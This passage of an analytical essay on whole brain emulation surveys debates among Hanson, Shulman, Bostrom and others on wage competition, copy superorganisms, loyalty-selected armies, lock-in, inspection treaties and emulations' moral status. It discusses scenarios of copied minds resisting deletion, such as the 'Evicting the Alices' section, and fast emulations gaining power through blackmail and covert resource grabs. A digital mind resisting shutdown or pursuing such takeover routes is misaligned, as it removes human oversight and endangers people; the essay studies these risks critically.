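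In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Nick Bostrom described two bad outcomes of this kind of selection. In one, people remain conscious but lose everything they enjoy. Humans like jokes, dancing, friendship and sport partly because such tastes helped our ancestors to survive and have children. These tastes might not help emulations compete, since the most competitive life might be unbroken, repetitive work. In the other outcome, engineers learn to divide minds into modules. An emulation rents a module that is better at arithmetic than its own, then one that is better at planning, until little of the original person is left. If consciousness depends on how a whole human mind is organized, this could produce an advanced and wealthy civilization in which nobody feels anything.

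Competition might lead to neither ending. Consciousness may come with the abilities employers would pay for, in which case no competitor could save money by dropping it. Enjoyment may also be useful, since someone who likes their work needs less supervision. Bostrom also considered whether art and wit might survive as displays of quality, like a peacock's tail. He doubted we could rely on this, because minds that could inspect one another directly might not need displays.

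Hanson is much more cheerful. He points out that most humans before the industrial era, and almost all animals, have lived close to subsistence. In his account, emulations would too, but without hunger, sickness, dirt or physical pain, and they would spend their free time in spectacularly beautiful virtual places. They would be about as able as today's heads of state and Olympic gold medallists, would perhaps work 12 hours a day, and would mostly think it is good to be an emulation. A review of the book in Econlib (2016) accepted the technology for the sake of argument but still complained that "the reasoning simply isn't very rigorous". Hanson's detailed predictions do depend on long chains of assumptions, though his prediction that wages would fall needs only a few of them.

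Hanson and Bostrom disagree partly about timing. *The Age of Em* assumes that nobody can usefully reorganize an emulated brain beyond small adjustments, so everyone in it is still recognizably human. Bostrom's unconscious civilization requires larger changes to be possible. Hanson said in 1994 that the era of emulations would end once people could merge minds or split off parts of them, and that he found it hard to see further. In his book the era lasts only a year or two by the calendar, although its fast inhabitants would experience it as very long. Both could therefore be right if a busy and fairly contented population of copied people gave way to Bostrom's modules a few years later.

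They also differ about whether a life is good because the person living it says so. Competition would favour people who value life even when it is hard, so most emulations would say they were glad to exist. They could be right, since some people love their work more than anything else, and a world of a billion such people might contain a great deal of happiness. But employers would have just as much reason to copy someone who felt miserable and never complained, and that person would also say they were glad to exist.

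### The case for superorganisms

In Hanson's scenario, emulations compete mostly as individuals or as loosely cooperating families of copies. Shulman thinks that in an unregulated market these emulations would lose to superorganisms, whose members accept deletion for the sake of the group. *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (Shulman, 2010), the abstract of a talk he gave at Oxford in January 2010, extends the idea to any copyable program that can do human jobs.

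One advantage Shulman describes is that copies could always work at their best. People get tired, bored and distracted, and they sleep. A superorganism could save a member at its most alert, start a copy for each short task, delete the copy when the task was done, and use the hardware to run a fresh one. He estimates that this might multiply productivity severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour.

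Suppose an independent emulation competing with the superorganism works 12 hours a day and averages 70% of its best performance. It produces the equivalent of 8.4 hours of peak work on hardware that costs $24 a day, or about $2.86 per peak hour. The superorganism's cost per peak hour is close to $1. Once competition among several superorganisms lowers the price to about $1, the independent emulation earns about $8.40 a day and can't pay the $24 rent on its hardware.

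Training gives large groups a second advantage, since an experiment costs the same however many workers later benefit from it. A month-long trial of different teaching methods on 1,000 copies would use about $720,000 of hardware in this example. If the best method made a million workers 1% more productive, it would be worth $10,000 an hour and would repay the cost in three days. A group of a hundred workers would need more than 80 years to recover it. Improvements that work only on the mind they were tested on help the largest groups even more, because a group can't buy them from outsiders. But a group can run such trials cheaply only if the unsuccessful copies accept deletion, or if it deletes them without asking.

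The group could also hold back from copying. Suppose one lineage has learned to do a job that nobody else can, customers will spend a total of $1 million an hour on it, and each copy costs $1 an hour to run. With a million copies at work, each earns $1 and the lineage makes no profit. With half a million, each earns $2 and the lineage makes $500,000 an hour, which it could spend on further experiments. But each copy could then gain by making one more, which would earn $2 and cost $1. Software companies use copyright law to deal with a similar temptation. Shulman expects a superorganism to manage without the law, because its members care about the group's profit and not about having copies of their own.

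He argues that at subsistence wages even a modest advantage would be decisive, because the more productive lineage can offer slightly more for hardware, which pushes the price above what everyone else can earn.

### Hanson's reply

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson responds to the general claim that shared values give groups an advantage and to the particular reasons for expecting emulations to share them. He first points to nature and history, where the cells and brain regions of one animal work closely together, families and firms less so, and species and nations hardly at all. He argues that if sharing values were easy and coordination so beneficial, larger groups should have achieved both by now.

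Hanson also doubts that sharing values would be easy. Shulman's argument works best if someone can keep a mind's values in one place and install them unchanged wherever the group needs them. Hanson says it is "far from obvious" that values can be separated from the rest of a mind so neatly. A copy that spends a year learning to negotiate also learns what to want from people. The group would have to keep finding and removing such differences in values, which might take a lot of work.

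Restarting every worker from one central copy would avoid those differences but make the workers less capable. Nobody knows how to combine two differently trained brains into one that has both skills, and a single copy trained in both jobs would probably be worse at each than a specialist. Hanson thinks the group would also lose much of its capacity to innovate. He doubts that workers could be selected for extra loyalty without losing something else, such as mental agility, because evolution has already had a long time to make humans good members of loyal teams.

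His strongest point is that the benefits don't require shared values. Farmers who couldn't get enough food from their land used to starve, and better farmers replaced them. Property, contracts and trade were enough for this to happen. Emulations could make even stricter contracts, because a copy can accept its terms before it exists. An emulation would agree that its next copy will begin with certain resources and end when that copy can no longer pay for its hardware. The economy would need property rights anyway, to stop emulations from robbing or enslaving strangers, and extending them to copies of the same person would cost little more.

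Even identical values don't ensure cooperation. A reader of the post pointed out that copies who all believe the individual comes first would share a value and still make a poor superorganism. Each copy would pursue its own interests, which would conflict with those of the others.

Hanson's reply weakens parts of Shulman's case, but not the gains from peak performance, which Hanson accepts. In his book, "spurs" do most of the work. These are copies that begin with the working day and end or retire when it finishes. He estimates that they would cut costs by a factor of two or three, though what they learned would be lost. The case for training experiments also holds if enough people will sign the contracts. Neither practice needs a superorganism, provided that somebody enforces the contract when a copy changes its mind at the end of the day. Whoever owns the hardware could easily do that,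 which is a good reason to worry about such contracts.

Shared values matter most where contracts are hardest to enforce. Shulman mentions protection against piracy and political action, and neither pirates nor foreign governments will honour an agreement just because a court orders them to. In a well-policed economy, where courts can reach every data centre, Hanson is probably right that trade would achieve most of the same gains. Between hostile states, or where the police are corrupt, members who cooperate without being watched would be much more valuable.

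The argument about thin margins can also count against superorganisms. If a 5% advantage lets a lineage drive out its rivals, a superorganism that gained 5% from coordination but lost 6% from duller workers would go bankrupt. Nobody can estimate either number today. Hanson concedes that training costs would make it efficient for many workers in a trade to be copies of one highly trained emulation, and that these copies would find it somewhat easier to coordinate. Large groups of near-identical specialists therefore seem likely on both accounts, but economics alone gives little reason to expect one group to absorb every trade.

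The two men agree about more than their exchange suggests. Both expect the winners, whether superorganisms or families of contractors, to work most of the time, regard deletion as routine and not insist on a private life that costs money.

### What the result depends on

These results depend on how markets are regulated as well as on emulation. Hanson says his book usually assumes competitive markets with little regulation. If a government instead licensed only enough copies to keep the legal workforce at 200,000, the wage with ε = 1 would be $5, and each emulation would keep $4 after paying for hardware. A minimum wage of $5 would have the same effect. Under either policy, customers would get a fifth as much legal work as in the free market.

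The rule would have to cover nearly every computer that could run an emulation. Hanson thinks that limiting copies worldwide would require strong surveillance, and Shulman suspects that the inspectors might have to be emulations too. Theft would be a particular problem. Hanson warned in 1994 that an emulation that lost a single copy to pirates might end up with millions of enslaved copies in hidden places. In his book he argues that low wages would remove most of the profit from slavery, since owners would still have to pay for a slave's hardware. That is true if free workers earn $1 an hour, but at the top of his range they earn $4, and an owner who spent $1 on hardware could keep the other $3.

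A country that restricted copying would risk falling far behind its rivals economically. Suppose two countries start with equal economies. One restricts copying and doubles its output in a year, while the other doubles its output every month. After a year, the second economy would be about two thousand times as large as the first. Shulman expects the first country either to abandon its rules before that happens or to come under the second's influence. Countries that grew at more similar rates would have time to negotiate, and a country that could defend itself cheaply might accept being poorer and keep its rules.

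This selection would also require emulations to be cheaper than any other way of doing the work. If software not copied from a brain could do the lawyer's job for ten cents an hour, no emulation would find work at $1, and the selection would never start. *The Age of Em* assumes that other AI will be less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrive. Recent progress in AI has made that much less likely. The pressures might remain, but they would act on other software instead of emulations.

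In *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century*, Eth, Foust and Whale (2014) treat two uncertainties about the technology up to 2063 as the greatest: the choice between cooperation and competition, and whether engineers can build tiny probes that collect data inside a living brain. They derive four scenarios from these and judge the most likely to be one in which emulation succeeds and people use it for "moderately cooperative ends".

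But moderate cooperation may not be enough to change the outcome. In the lawyer example, the wage collapsed even though 99 out of 100 emulations refused to work for low pay. If almost all countries limited copying and one did not, that country could supply the world's labour over the internet. Cooperation protects wages, and whatever values depend on leisure, only if those who cooperate can stop or exclude those who don't. Eth and colleagues could therefore be right about the general culture even if Hanson is right about the labour market.

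### Competition beyond the reach of law

Any such enforcement would be hardest in space, where distance could make it impossible. Hanson, in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), models colonists who send out "seeds", small craft that each try to settle a new star system and launch more seeds from there. Nobody enforces property rights in empty systems, so each belongs to whoever arrives first. If colonists launch N seeds and it takes A launches, on average, for one to survive the journey, then the number of new colonies per old colony is

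G = N / A

Suppose G is 2 at the edge of the settled region. Some colonists could then spend part of their resources on faster seeds instead of more seeds, and pull ahead without dying out. Their descendants would become the new edge. This continues until G is 1, when colonists can't give up any more seeds for speed. By then a colony may launch a million seeds of which one succeeds. It would also be worth launching far fewer seeds to make each one tougher. In Hanson's model, a thousand very tough seeds are as valuable as a million half as tough, or a trillion a quarter as tough.

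Colonists who cared about anything other than speed would fall behind, so those left at the frontier would care about speed. Shulman fears that these emulations would use nearly all the resources within reach to travel faster rather than to support lives worth living.

A patient civilization might avoid this. It could race as fast as anyone, keep the instruction to build happy societies in its seeds' memory, and follow it once there was nowhere new to go. The instruction would take up almost no space. If it slowed the seeds by one part in a trillion, they would fall behind by a hundredth of a light-year over ten billion light-years. Error-correcting codes could protect the instruction from random changes like those that drive biological evolution. The race would eventually end, because the expansion of the universe puts distant galaxies out of reach. The plan requires settlers to have the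 self-control to stop racing, and to defend what they have built against anyone who is still racing.

The number of generations also matters. Hanson's colonists make short hops and reproduce many times, so selection has many chances to act. *Space races* considers settlers who travel much farther at each step. They would have few generations, so competition among them might lead to different strategies.

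Hanson (2008) later concluded that our descendants' behaviour on the frontier will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial period. For Shulman, that period ends when colonists scatter too widely for anyone to govern. He thinks emulations would see the danger and try, before that point, to form a singleton, a single authority that no rival can challenge. But the competition that motivated them might already have produced emulations with inhuman values, and those emulations would found the singleton. He therefore recommends choosing and testing the first emulations for benevolence, while there are still few enough for the choice to matter.

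## Could emulations be used to seize power and keep it?

A government or company that controlled the first emulations might choose them for obedience rather than benevolence. Rulers have always depended on many people who could refuse to help them. When hardline Soviet officials tried to remove Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Emulation might let a ruler replace such people with copies of one reliable person. It might also help a small group win power, by thinking faster than its rivals or by running copies of its members on stolen computers.

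### An army copied from one officer

In the 2008 debate that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprinted, Shulman imagines a state that scans only a few people, chosen for intelligence, expertise and loyalty. It tests copies of them, some to destruction, and can then staff an entire army, police force and civil service from a saved copy of the most reliable candidate. Some copies operate military robots while others watch the human population, and regular restarts keep them all loyal.

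Testing emulations could help a ruler as much as copying them. Suppose one officer in ten would refuse an order to fire on a crowd. In an ordinary army of a million such officers, about 100,000 would refuse, and the ruler couldn't tell in advance which ones. A million copies of one officer, started from the same file, would either mostly obey or mostly refuse. The ruler could find out which by giving a few copies the order in a simulation, and could pick a different officer if they refused.

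Shulman suggests that such a state might have a loyal copy for each of its other residents. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about one full-time employee for every 180 people and also relied on informers. If hardware cost $1 an hour, as in the lawyer example, watching one person around the clock would cost $8,760 a year. Few governments could afford that for everybody, but many could if hardware cost a tenth as much.

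Hanson doubted that early emulations would be so cooperative. He pointed out that twins fight and ideologues split into factions, and he expected profit-seeking firms to scan people who were sane and could earn high wages, who would not necessarily be extremely loyal. Shulman expected governments to nationalize any such firm. Even if they didn't, he replied, its chief executive might prefer to scan friends and relatives, because copies who shared the firm's aims would be more profitable. He added that social democrats, libertarians or utilitarians might run the same kind of project if they thought somebody worse would otherwise do it first. Hanson is probably right about what an ordinary labour market would select for, but a single government that selected for loyalty would make Shulman's scenario possible.

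Shulman's later abstract, *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?* (2012), says it would be reassuring if the first widely deployed emulations were mentally stable, humane, and loyal to the existing order or to the human population. A tyrant would also want stable and loyal emulations, but would have good reason to reject humane ones.

An enemy who stole one member of an army of copies might be able to win over the whole army. The enemy could try a million different arguments, bribes and threats on the stolen copy, restarting it after each failure, until one worked, and the same approach might then work on the rest. People who fight their way to power are seldom content to take orders, even from someone exactly like them, so a ruler who copied himself to avoid depending on anyone else would have trouble getting his copies to obey.

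*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a similar danger without emulation. A dictator could build an army and police force of drones and robots that obey him with total loyalty and put down any uprising. If a state already had such forces, emulated soldiers would add little to its power. They would matter more to a ruler who didn't trust the AI controlling those forces and preferred emulations of a person whose character he knew.

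### Thinking faster than everyone else

A group of emulations running at a thousand times normal speed would have nearly three years to think in a single day. Shulman describes how it might use this time to gain resources before anyone knew it existed. It could anonymously approach a few dozen billionaires and chief executives who controlled large numbers of computers, and prove its abilities by immediately producing a long, original piece of writing on a subject they chose. It could then get their help through persuasion, blackmail, or the promise of a share of its future wealth. If it needed to act in the physical world, it could hire people to follow its instructions while wearing cameras, microphones and, Shulman imagines, remote-controlled bombs.

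He thinks that if a major government ran the project, its emulations could do billions of person-years of skilled work, build the infrastructure they needed within days, and extend their control to the rest of the planet. Other countries could stop this only by risking nuclear war.

The claim that this could happen within days is the least convincing part of the story. Extra thinking time doesn't speed up physical processes such as construction, and a group that fits three years of deliberation into one day still has only the previous day's intelligence reports. Its advantage would be greatest in work done almost entirely on computers, such as hacking, software design and online persuasion. If early emulations could run at only about five times human speed, as the memo discussed earlier claims, they would have five days of thinking time for each day of events. That would help a government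 in a crisis, but a larger human staff could provide much of the same benefit.

Hanson called Shulman's comments "crazy paranoid rants". He thought emulation was no more winner-take-all than most other cost-cutting technologies, and that firms and countries would adopt it because it was profitable. He also pointed out that war has become rarer. James Miller answered that war is rare mainly because it is currently unprofitable, and that among the Yanomamö, an Amazonian people, more than a third of men die in warfare. Shulman said he thought peace was possible, but that an unstable arms race would end safely only if the rivals had treaties backed by inspection or could trust the leading developer's motives.

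Hanson's historical argument is partly convincing, since most states that could gain from attacking a neighbour this year will not do it. But emulation could weaken that restraint, because loyal copies would make it easier to occupy a conquered country, and a government staffed by copies might care much less about its own losses.

### Stolen computers

If emulation existed, a hacker who stole a computer could use it to run a worker who would help him steal more. Eckersley and Sandberg therefore argue that the danger depends heavily on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can enforce their property rights over their computers' processing time, but it is more likely to destabilize relations between countries if that time is easy to steal.

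A small calculation shows how sharply the outcome could change. Let R be the average number of new computers that each stolen one helps to capture before its owner recovers it. After n rounds, attackers who began with 1,000 stolen computers hold

1,000 × Rⁿ

If R is 0.9, the attack dies out after capturing about 10,000 computers in total, including the first thousand. If R is 1.1, the attackers hold about 117,000 computers after 50 rounds and nearly 14 million after 100. A modest improvement in security could therefore determine whether a theft leads to a change of government. In reality, R would change during the attack as the easiest targets ran out and owners learned how the attackers were getting in.

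Defenders could run emulations too, and would start with far more computers to run them on. Millions of tireless emulated programmers might find most of the flaws in existing software before attackers did. But attackers need only one flaw that the defenders have missed, and if most computers run the same software, that flaw can give them access to most computers. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively expect that defenders can keep the computers secure, which is also why they favour open research.

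If they are wrong, the state with an army of copies might be among the first victims. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that a cyber-attack can disable a country's military power or give the attacker control of it. An enemy that broke into the army's data centre could replace the file from which all the soldiers start each day, without having to win any of them over.

Carboncopies, a non-profit organization that promotes brain emulation, sees no threat of large-scale violence from emulations. It argues that an emulation bent on destruction would expose itself by its enormous power consumption and suspicious hardware purchases, unless it ran in one of the few very large data centres, which people monitor constantly. These signs would probably expose someone who built a secret data centre in a warehouse. They would be less useful against a thief who spread copies over many other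 people's computers, since each owner would see only a slightly higher electricity bill. Neither these signs nor monitoring would help against a government or company that owned the data centre and employed the people monitoring it.

### Would retaliation deter a superorganism?

Shulman uses an imaginary war to show why a society of copies might be more dangerous than one of individuals. Two powers have weapons of mass destruction. Either could destroy the other by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's inhabitants. In a society of individuals who care about their own survival, everyone would face a 90% chance of death, so the threat should deter them from attacking. Copies in a superorganism would see losing 90% of their population as no worse than the deletions they accept every day. The survivors could use the spoils of war to build new hardware and then make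 new copies.

The people who decide on wars have rarely represented the average citizen, so the contrast with humans is weaker than it looks. In 1957 Mao Zedong told communist leaders in Moscow that if a nuclear war killed half of humanity, the other half would survive and the world would become socialist. The example also doesn't strictly require a superorganism. An independent emulation with a recent backup in a deep bunker might also regard the war as the loss of a few days' memories, if it counted the restored copy as itself and trusted someone to restart it.

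However, rebuilding hardware would be harder than copying minds. Retaliation would destroy computers as well as the minds on them, and growing back from a tenth of the original hardware takes about 3.3 doublings. That is less than four months if hardware doubles every month, but almost seven years if it doubles every two years. Both estimates hold only if the surviving tenth includes power stations and factories that can make chips. A sensible defender would target those first and try to find the bunkers holding the backups. The attacker might also gain little, since a first strike that completely destroyed the other power would leave few working computers to seize.

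A third power would change the calculation more than any of this. Suppose three countries have 100 units of hardware each. If one destroys another and retaliation leaves it with 10 units, the third still has 100, and the attacker never catches up if both grow at the same rate. Even if the superorganism does not fear death, an alarmed and stronger rival could then thwart its aims.

With only two powers, the example is stronger than these objections suggest. If a superorganism simply wants as much of the world's resources as possible, and can afford to wait while it rebuilds, then it gains on average by attacking whenever

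p > s

where p is its chance of ending up with everything and s is the share it could keep in peace. Between equals s is one half, so it would accept almost a 50% risk of its own complete destruction. A superorganism that cared more about securing a moderate share than about getting all of it would be more cautious. Whether deterrence works would therefore depend on values that a rival might find very hard to discover.

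### Evicting the Alices

Conflict could also begin inside a country, between emulations and the humans who own the computers they run on. In his essay "'Evicting' Brain Emulations", Shulman imagines a Google server farm that runs millions of copies of a woman called Alice, all programmers who specialize in one language. A new language comes into use, and copies of a man called Bob, trained in it, offer the same work for less. The Alices can no longer pay for their hardware, and they know that Google will soon delete them.

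The Alices have little to lose by resisting. They are skilled, closely related, and far more numerous than Google's human shareholders. They would also have many potential allies, because nearly every other emulation earns a subsistence wage and can expect some new Bob to displace it too. Shulman notes that owning wealth is different from having the capacity for political or violent action, which often goes with numbers, ability and access to weapons. Humans living on their investments would be an unusually prosperous minority, and he says that most genocides of the past century involved robbing and murdering such a minority.

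He concludes from this that emulations will probably take humans' property if nobody can reliably control them. But if somebody can control them so well that whole lineages submit to deletion, somebody could also use them to conquer the world. The comfortable retirement that Hanson predicted for humans seems to require the same kind of control that would make a takeover possible.

Hanson's reply, "When Life Is Cheap, Death Is Cheap", rejects both halves. Many poor societies have accepted the starvation of the poor, the killing of unproductive old people, and mass slavery, and he observes that the great majority were not totalitarian. He also lists ordinary precautions that owners could take. They could fit hardware with devices that track and disable it, as lenders do with cars. They could make revolts harder to organize by introducing new models gradually and separating copies that will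 become obsolete at the same time. They could train copies of the same person for several trades, so that the lineage would survive if one trade disappeared, or let some copies of a person own the hardware and decide when to switch the others off. They could also choose workers who had never rebelled, even in simulated revolts.

If necessary, owners could promise retirement in a slow virtual world, which might be cheap. A million Alices running at a thousandth of normal speed would need only as much processing as a thousand at normal speed. If running one at normal speed costs $1 an hour, that comes to about $9 a year for each retiree. Storage would cost extra, though less for copies that differ only slightly. But Hanson expects societies that avoided such guarantees and had few revolts to have a competitive advantage.

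Shulman agreed that these methods might work, but said this supported his conclusion that powerful means of control would exist. He asked Hanson how likely it was that a secret government project with a six-month lead could use them to take over the world. Hanson did not give a probability but replied that repossessing bodies and checking job candidates' histories were familiar practices that came nowhere near creating a world dictatorship.

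The two halves of the dilemma are less tightly connected than Shulman claims. If a thousand landlords rented hardware to emulations and each could evict only their own tenants, none of them would have a dictator's power, just as mortgage lenders today don't control the army. But some of Hanson's precautions would help a dictator. A simulated revolt that identifies docile programmers would also identify docile soldiers, and if one company or ministry came to own most of the hardware, it would already be able to shut off the emulations running on it.

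### Rulers who don't die

A seizure of power is a much smaller catastrophe if the regime ends when its ruler dies. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* lists war, resistance and failed succession as the usual reasons totalitarian states have fallen. In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in a 2008 book on global catastrophes, the economist Bryan Caplan examined why such regimes have been short-lived. Econlib published an earlier statement of his argument in 2005. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted less than thirteen years before it lost a war, and after Mao died, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to relatively normal lives. Caplan asks whether regimes like these were bound to fail or were merely unlucky. If they were unlucky, a future regime could learn from their mistakes.

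Caplan thinks that how long such a regime lasts depends mainly on succession. A dictator has to pass power to someone who still believes in the system. But future leaders have to deal with the outside world, and seeing freer countries do better weakens their faith. Deng Xiaoping, for example, had worked in France as a young man.

Emulation would weaken each of these causes of change. 80,000 Hours' *Whole brain emulation* warns that digital people could lock in values for a long time because they don't die or physically age. An emulated dictator would need no successor, and officials who restarted each day from the same file would never gradually lose their faith. Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, went further in a 2021 essay on digital people, pointing out that whoever designed a virtual world could program it to undo unwanted changes. If a different leader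 or religion began to prevail, the program could return the whole society, including everyone's minds, to an earlier state.

A dictator might be reluctant to be scanned, though. Scanning would kill him, and he would then exist only as a file that technicians could edit, copy or delete. He would have to trust them far more than a living ruler has to trust his bodyguards. If he ran continuously, he might change his mind over the centuries, so the regime could change even without a successor. If he restarted from the same file every morning to prevent that, whoever wrote his daily briefing could largely decide what he did. Running two copies of him as a precaution would create two people with an equal claim to rule.

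Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) concluded in *AGI and Lock-in* that institutions relying on AGI of any kind, including emulations, could probably pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. To do so, an institution would have to preserve a record of its values, carry out the intentions in that record, and prevent anyone from disrupting it.

Computers are extremely good at preserving records. Suppose an institution keeps several copies of its constitution and regularly corrects them by majority vote, and that each copy has a one-in-a-million chance, p, of an error at a given place between checks. With three copies, the chance that the majority is wrong is about 3p², or three in a trillion. With five, it is about 10p³, or one in a hundred thousand trillion.

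Carrying out a founder's intentions is harder, because a constitution can't anticipate every case. An institution could keep a saved copy of its founder and ask him how to interpret his words. But his values would probably be spread across many habits and intuitions, so they might change as he learned enough about an unfamiliar situation to judge it. An AI with a separate, fixed statement of its goals would be more predictable, if anyone could build one. Emulation may therefore be a better way to preserve a person than a policy.

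To prevent disruption, the institution would have to remove the older causes of instability that Finnveden and colleagues list, which include foreign intervention and new technologies or social changes that favour new values. Emulation might largely deal with ageing and rebellion, but it would not by itself protect a dictator from foreign intervention or defeat in war.

Karnofsky later called his discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" in *Weak point in "most important century"*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. He said that no detailed technical report supported it, only informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel. He had also been criticized on this point on Hanson's blog. *AGI and Lock-in*, which Riedel co-wrote, supplied much of the missing detail, though its account of what a dominant institution could do is stronger than its account of how likely one is to exist.

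Estimates of that likelihood are little better than guesses. In a highly simplified calculation, 80,000 Hours put the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1%. In his chapter, Caplan gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He thought the chance depended heavily on how many independent countries survived, falling to 0.1% if their number didn't decrease and rising to 25% if only one remained. In a 2008 post on Econlib, he wrote that anyone who feared for their own future because of the chapter was taking him too seriously. None of these estimates is specifically about emulation.

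### Inspectors who forget

Copies loyal enough to serve a dictator could equally be used to enforce a ban on biological weapons. Shulman gives this possibility as much weight as the danger. He suggests that loyal copies could regulate experiments on emulations, limit copying, or uphold a liberal democratic constitution. If police emulations restarted each day from a saved state in which they were committed to that constitution, they might refuse illegal orders more reliably than any human force.

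They could also make treaties possible between countries that distrust each other. Arms-control agreements often fail because inspectors thorough enough to catch cheating would also learn secrets useful in an attack. Shulman's solution assumes that each country's government consists of copies from its own superorganism, and it works roughly as follows:

1. Each country contributes copies of its own people to a joint inspection team, so that it has to trust only its own members.
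2. The team runs inside a program that protects it from tampering. The program's code is public, and every country can check it.
3. All the members see the same information from cameras and other sensors as they inspect a site or question people.
4. Each member has an independent way to warn the outside world of a violation, so the others cannot silence it.
5. All other messages are public and too short to contain a hidden code.
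6. The team regularly returns to its saved state and forgets what it has seen.

An inspector that could report only "compliant" or "violation" once a day would send 365 bits a year, enough to store about 45 characters of text. A country could therefore let its rival's inspectors into its most secret laboratories with little fear that they would reveal how its weapons worked.

The plan has practical problems. The host country would probably own the building and the electricity supply, and might own the computer. It could feed the team false pictures, or install a chip that did something other than run the published program. The team could demand to bring its own hardware, but the host would worry about what was hidden inside it. Forgetting could also make a weapons programme harder to detect, since the programme may look innocent on any one day and suspicious only over several months. The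 team could keep a sealed record that only its successors could read, but others would then have a reason to steal it.

Even so, the arrangement has two advantages over sending human inspectors. A government could test a foreign emulation's honesty a thousand times before letting it in, and the emulation wouldn't have to remember a secret laboratory after inspecting it.

### Remedy or catastrophe

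If more and more countries joined such a system and accepted its enforcement, they would gradually create a singleton. Shulman thinks superorganisms would make a singleton easier to form. This increases the risk that a singleton with terrible values takes over, but reduces the risk that nobody can stop competition from eliminating everything people value. He told Hanson that the singleton he had in mind need not be unpleasantly totalitarian.

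Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, writing for the Foresight Institute, a Californian technology think tank, prefer approaches to existential risk that avoid the dangers of centralized "solutions". Their paper opens with James Madison's remark that a government must first be able to control the governed and then be obliged to control itself. Loyal copies would make it much easier for a government to control the governed but harder to oblige it to control itself, because officials who refuse orders, soldiers who desert and citizens who organize in secret have helped restrain governments.

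Even a singleton that only banned a few weapons and limited copying, and left every other decision to its members, would need Shulman's inspectors to observe and test everyone in the world. A later government could use the same inspectors to look for dissidents. Caplan's estimates suggest a further danger, because a singleton formed to prevent war would also remove the foreign rivals who have ended many tyrannies and whose example has undermined others.

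Which risk is worse depends mainly on whether a mistake could be corrected. Competing countries can make terrible mistakes without all making the same one. Some losses might still be permanent, such as the disappearance of humane values from most of the population. A singleton could prevent those losses, but if its founders chose the wrong values or the wrong people, nobody outside it could correct the mistake. The founders could make the treaty expire unless every country renewed it, but then each member would know when it had to be ready for war by.

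## How could emulations be mistreated, and what carries over to other digital minds?

If emulations can suffer, whoever holds a person's file can make that person suffer any number of times, possibly without anyone outside the computer finding out. Emulations might also be mistreated in jobs where they are useful to someone. Examples include an inspector who forgets each day's work, a soldier who is restarted every morning, and a programmer who can be deleted by the owner of the computer she runs on.

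### Would anyone be there to suffer?

Brains are the only things we know to produce experience, and an emulation reproduces how a brain works. Functionalists, who hold that mental states depend on what a system's parts do and not on what they are made of, should therefore expect an accurate emulation to feel pain whenever the original brain would. In a 2020 survey, functionalism was the most popular view of consciousness among philosophers of mind, though only 36% accepted or leaned towards it.

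Several respondents to *Futures with Digital Minds* defended the idea that chips can support experience, using an argument that the philosopher David Chalmers made famous. Suppose surgeons replace a woman's neurons one at a time with chips that do exactly the same job. She still says that coffee smells good, because the signals reaching her mouth haven't changed. If chips can't support experience, hers must either vanish when one particular neuron is replaced or fade while she sincerely insists that nothing has changed. Both seem implausible, so her experience probably survives.

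That argument fits a brain of chips better than it fits an emulation on an ordinary computer, where a few processors take turns calculating what billions of neurons would do. Opponents think this difference matters. The philosopher John Searle argued that a program can't produce a mind any more than a simulated storm can make someone wet. But a simulated calculator does add, so the comparison supports his argument only if pain is more like wetness than like addition. Others, including the neuroscientist Anil Seth, connect feeling with life. A living body needs to keep regulating itself to survive, and on this view a program that regulates simulated blood sugar has no such need.

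A different objection comes from integrated information theory, according to which consciousness depends on how strongly the physical parts of a system affect one another as a whole. Its supporters say that an ordinary computer scores very low on this measure whatever program it runs. A perfect emulation on such a computer could then complain of a headache and feel nothing, while the same network built into brain-like chips might feel the pain. If the theory is right, changing the hardware could give an emulation the capacity to suffer, or take it away, without changing what the emulation says.

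Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, consider it reasonable to give at least a 50% probability that a working human emulation would be conscious and have interests that matter morally, and unreasonable to give less than 1% that it would have interests comparable to a person's. They add that a future AI model might have a moral claim even without consciousness, if it has desires or pursues goals. Experts in the forecasting survey mostly doubted this, giving a median probability of 10% that a computer system without experience could be benefited or harmed. But even a 1% risk of serious harm is far more than airlines or drinks companies may impose on their customers.

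### Animals come first

In *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), Sandberg proposed a principle of analogy for this uncertainty, which is to assume that an emulated animal could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly. A laboratory that would need to give a rat painkillers before an operation should give the emulated rat an equivalent. In a 2015 talk, *How much should we care for virtual mice?*, he applied the same reasoning to experiments too painful to carry out on a living animal.

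Pain relief might work better in an emulation than in a biological brain. If researchers knew which neurons carry pain, they could switch those off and leave the rest of the brain alone. Researchers studying pain couldn't do this, because it would remove what they were trying to study.

The principle is harder to apply to the number of animals used, which committees that license animal research try to keep low. A limit of a hundred mice is clear when the mice are living, but a laboratory with one emulated mouse could run the same painful hour a million times and claim to have used one animal. Counting runs instead of files would close this gap. Emulation also wouldn't immediately spare living animals. Sandberg said in a talk that Gizmodo reported that scientists will probably have to experiment on real animals to make virtual ones accurate enough to replace them.

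An early emulation would also differ from its original. Suppose a model of a rat reproduces the circuits that start pain but not the slower chemistry that dampens it. The rat would recover within an hour, while the emulation might never recover. Protections suited to the rat would then be too weak for the emulation, so the principle of treating them alike is a sensible starting point but doesn't guarantee enough protection.

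### Damaged people and unanswerable consent

The same problem would be worse with people. There would probably be many failed attempts before the first successful human emulation, and some would be accurate enough to feel something. An emulation with a fault in its language areas couldn't report that it was terrified. One with wrong update rules might be cheerful for a day and then deteriorate over weeks. If an emulation's distress didn't show on its simulated face, it would look like noise in the data to the people who made it.

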